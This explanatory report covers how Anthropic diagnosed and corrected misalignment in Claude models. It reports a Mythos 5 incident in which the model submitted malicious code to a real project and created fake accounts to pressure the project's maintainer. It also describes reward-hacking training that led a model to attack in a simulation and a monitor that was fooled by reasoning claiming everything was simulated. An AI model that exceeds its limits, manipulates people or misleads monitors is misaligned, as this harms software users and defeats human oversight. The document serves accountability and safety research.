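To compare models, Anthropic wrote 12 simulated scenarios that provoke biased reasoning and ran each one five times per model. A language model scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. Classifiers also searched the models' reinforcement learning for milder forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut obeys the letter of a rule. The last column of the table comes from a separate hacking exercise that a model could solve only by exceeding its stated limits.

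| Model | Average biased-reasoning score | Episodes flagged late in reinforcement learning | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 to 5.9 (range for older models) | 2.6% | 21% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.4 | 2.1% | not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4.0 | 2.0% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.7 | 2.7% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.5% | 33% |

The two newest models have the lowest scores for biased reasoning. The flagged share was no higher at the end of reinforcement learning than at the start in any of the five models, so the training does not seem to have rewarded the fault directly. However, the flagged share is a poor guide to the test scores, because it was almost the same for Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1, whose scores are far apart.

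Anthropic found no single root cause for the improvement, but hypothesizes that it came from updated training environments, the tasks in which a model acts and earns rewards. The company had repaired or removed environments that rewarded cheating, and had added "alignment environments" that teach a model when to stop. In one kind, developers add a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

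The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from an experiment on Mythos 5. It started from a version saved midway through reinforcement learning, which had an average score of about 5.2. The original training from that point lowered the score to 4.1, while training with more alignment environments lowered it to 2.8. The extra environments made a difference of 1.3 points, about half the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the comparison involves only one model of each kind, and results also vary between training runs.

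Other changes probably contributed too. Mythos 5.1 already scored 1.9 on average early in its reinforcement learning, so most of its advantage must come from the very beginning of that stage or earlier.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of it. The first used early forms of a few alignment environments. The second left them out and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks that leaving out the environments was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misconduct.

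Comparing the two versions cannot show how much it contributed, because the new penalty may also have had an effect. A model that has learned not to ask questions may be less likely to ask whether it is allowed to attack a target.

Separating the effects of two changes takes four models: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. Anthropic had two of the four. Even with all four, the effect of one change may depend on whether the other is present. Suppose the score is 5 with neither change, 4 with either one alone and 2 with both. The first change lowers the score by 1 point without the second, but by 2 points with it. With ten changes, testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 training runs.

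Anthropic also suspects reward hacking explains why some models try to escape from their test environments more often than others. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit faulty rewards, then gave it a simplified simulation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. The experiment shows such training can make a model attack. But Mythos 5 was one of the eight, so the result does not explain the PyPI incident.

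Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, and it regards the improvement as a side effect of changes made for other reasons. Because nobody there had set out to correct biased reasoning, even a complete log of deliberate corrections would not have included this improvement.

### What the audits missed

Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. It has now added such a test, but its alignment training also includes impossible tasks, so a good score may become less informative. The same thing happened with its blackmail test when Anthropic trained models on similar scenarios.

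A single test can also give the wrong impression of overall progress. Mythos 5.1 scored much better than Opus 4.6 for biased reasoning, but took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs, compared with 21% for the older model. Anthropic advises against using the hacking exercise to rank models precisely, because the results depend on details of the automated auditor.

Outsiders can verify how a model behaves without seeing how its developer trained it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had an incident in July in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The institute then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi,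 Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in cases where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper also reports similar results in models from other companies.

Anthropic also replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Such tests can show that models behave differently without showing why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

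### What each kind of correction leaves behind

Seeing a change, understanding why it works and verifying its effect are separate tasks. Anthropic could see every change to Mythos 5 but did not know how much each one mattered. AISI could verify the model's behaviour without seeing the changes. How much a person can see or undo also depends on the kind of correction.

| Correction | What a person with full access can see | How to undo it | What remains to be found out |
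|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt line | The exact words | Delete the line | How often it changes a reply |
| Training data | Every example | Return to earlier weights, or train again without the data | What the model learned from it |
| Steering vector | The numbers, the layer and the strength | Set the strength to zero | What the vector represents |
| Weight edit | The changed numbers, if someone kept the original or the difference | Subtract the difference | What else it changed |
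| Training run by an AI agent | Code, logs and a paper that describes the method | Return to earlier weights | Whether the paper's explanation is right |

A company may publish only part of a prompt. When OpenAI printed the Nerdy prompt, it left out two passages.

Software can search a dataset for the word "goblin", but no keyword identifies biased reasoning. Anthropic had to use classifiers to find it, and could not check all of the classifiers' output by hand. A developer can return to earlier weights, as Anthropic did to test the alignment environments, only if it has saved them.

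Steering vectors are hard to interpret, and Anthropic found Mythos 5's activations similarly difficult. One of its tools, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in a paragraph of text, but the text is sometimes fabricated. Another, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word, so it can suggest only single words. The researchers treated a reading as meaningful evidence when both tools produced similar concepts.

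A weight edit turns W into W′ = W + Δ, so anyone who has kept W or Δ can restore the original. Removing one of several edits is harder, because each calculation starts from the weights that the previous edits left behind. Suppose a matrix has one row, W = (0, 0), and C is again the identity matrix. The first edit makes the key (1, 0) return 1:

Δ₁ = (1, 0)

The second edit should make the key (0.6, 0.8) return 1. After the first edit this key already returns 0.6, so the second adds only the missing 0.4:

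Δ₂ = 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32)

If a developer later subtracts Δ₁, the matrix becomes (0.24, 0.32) and the second key returns 0.4 instead of 1, so undoing the first correction breaks the second. To avoid this, the developer would have to restore the original weights and recalculate the second edit.

The automated researchers leave the most detailed record. Chen and colleagues freeze each method paper before any results exist, and if an agent changes approved code, a monitor has to approve the code again. A reader can then see exactly what ran and what the agent wrote about it beforehand. But a model's own account of its work can mislead. When one of Anthropic's monitors saw Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions, it flagged only about 1% of the actions in the PyPI incident, because it accepted the reasoning's claim that everything was simulated. When it saw only the actions, it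 flagged about 50%.

### What outsiders receive

When companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes its training in general terms and reports test results. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, has a section on whether the model publishes harmful material to public package repositories, as Mythos 5 did. But the commentator thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card's summary of the training does not differ meaningfully from those in earlier cards. Readers can see that Anthropic now reports a test for the fault, but not what it changed in training to correct it.

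Outsiders can run some tests themselves with Petri, the auditing tool used in the work by Chen and colleagues. Petri is a public version of Anthropic's internal tool, but the internal tool has more complex features than the original public release, so outsiders may not be able to repeat Anthropic's audits exactly. Anthropic also published the full transcript of the PyPI incident, which anyone can read to dispute the company's interpretation. However, many of the experiments involved editing the transcript and running the model again, which requires access to Mythos 5.

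Selected reviewers see more than the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic has also agreed to let METR independently investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with wide access that includes transcripts and interviews with employees. METR thinks such investigations require, among other things, the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would let a reviewer examine causes as well as behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

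The public still has to trust the reviewer's judgement on anything the company keeps secret. In November METR published a report on how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this report as separate from the investigation of the incidents. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check.

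### What the EU's rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a standard form that companies signing the code can use to meet this requirement. As The Decoder explains, they must provide the documentation on request to the EU's AI Office and to businesses that build on the model. The public is not entitled to see it.

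On the form, the developer gives a general description of the training process, including its main steps, the key design choices and what the model is meant to optimise for. The recommended length is 400 words. The sample answer in the copy published by Dastra describes all of post-training in one sentence, as training on human preferences for ten epochs to align the model with human values and make it more useful. A company that followed this example could leave out the Nerdy reward, its removal and the filtering of creature words.

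Another form field, reproduced by IBF Solutions, requires a company that has fine-tuned an existing general-purpose model to name the original. If the weights of both models are public, an outsider can subtract one set from the other. The result is the sum of every change, so it doesn't show which part belongs to which correction.

Providers must also publish a summary of their training data. European Commission guidance allows the summary to list the main data collections and describe other sources in narrative form. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, even providers exempt from keeping the technical documentation must publish one. But a dataset that corrects one fault can be small enough for a summary of the main collections to easily omit it. Anthropic's "difficult advice" dataset, used against blackmail, contained only 3 million tokens.

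None of these rules requires a separate record of each correction. For models that pose a systemic risk, Annex XI of the AI Act also requires a detailed description of adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, but not an entry for each fault.
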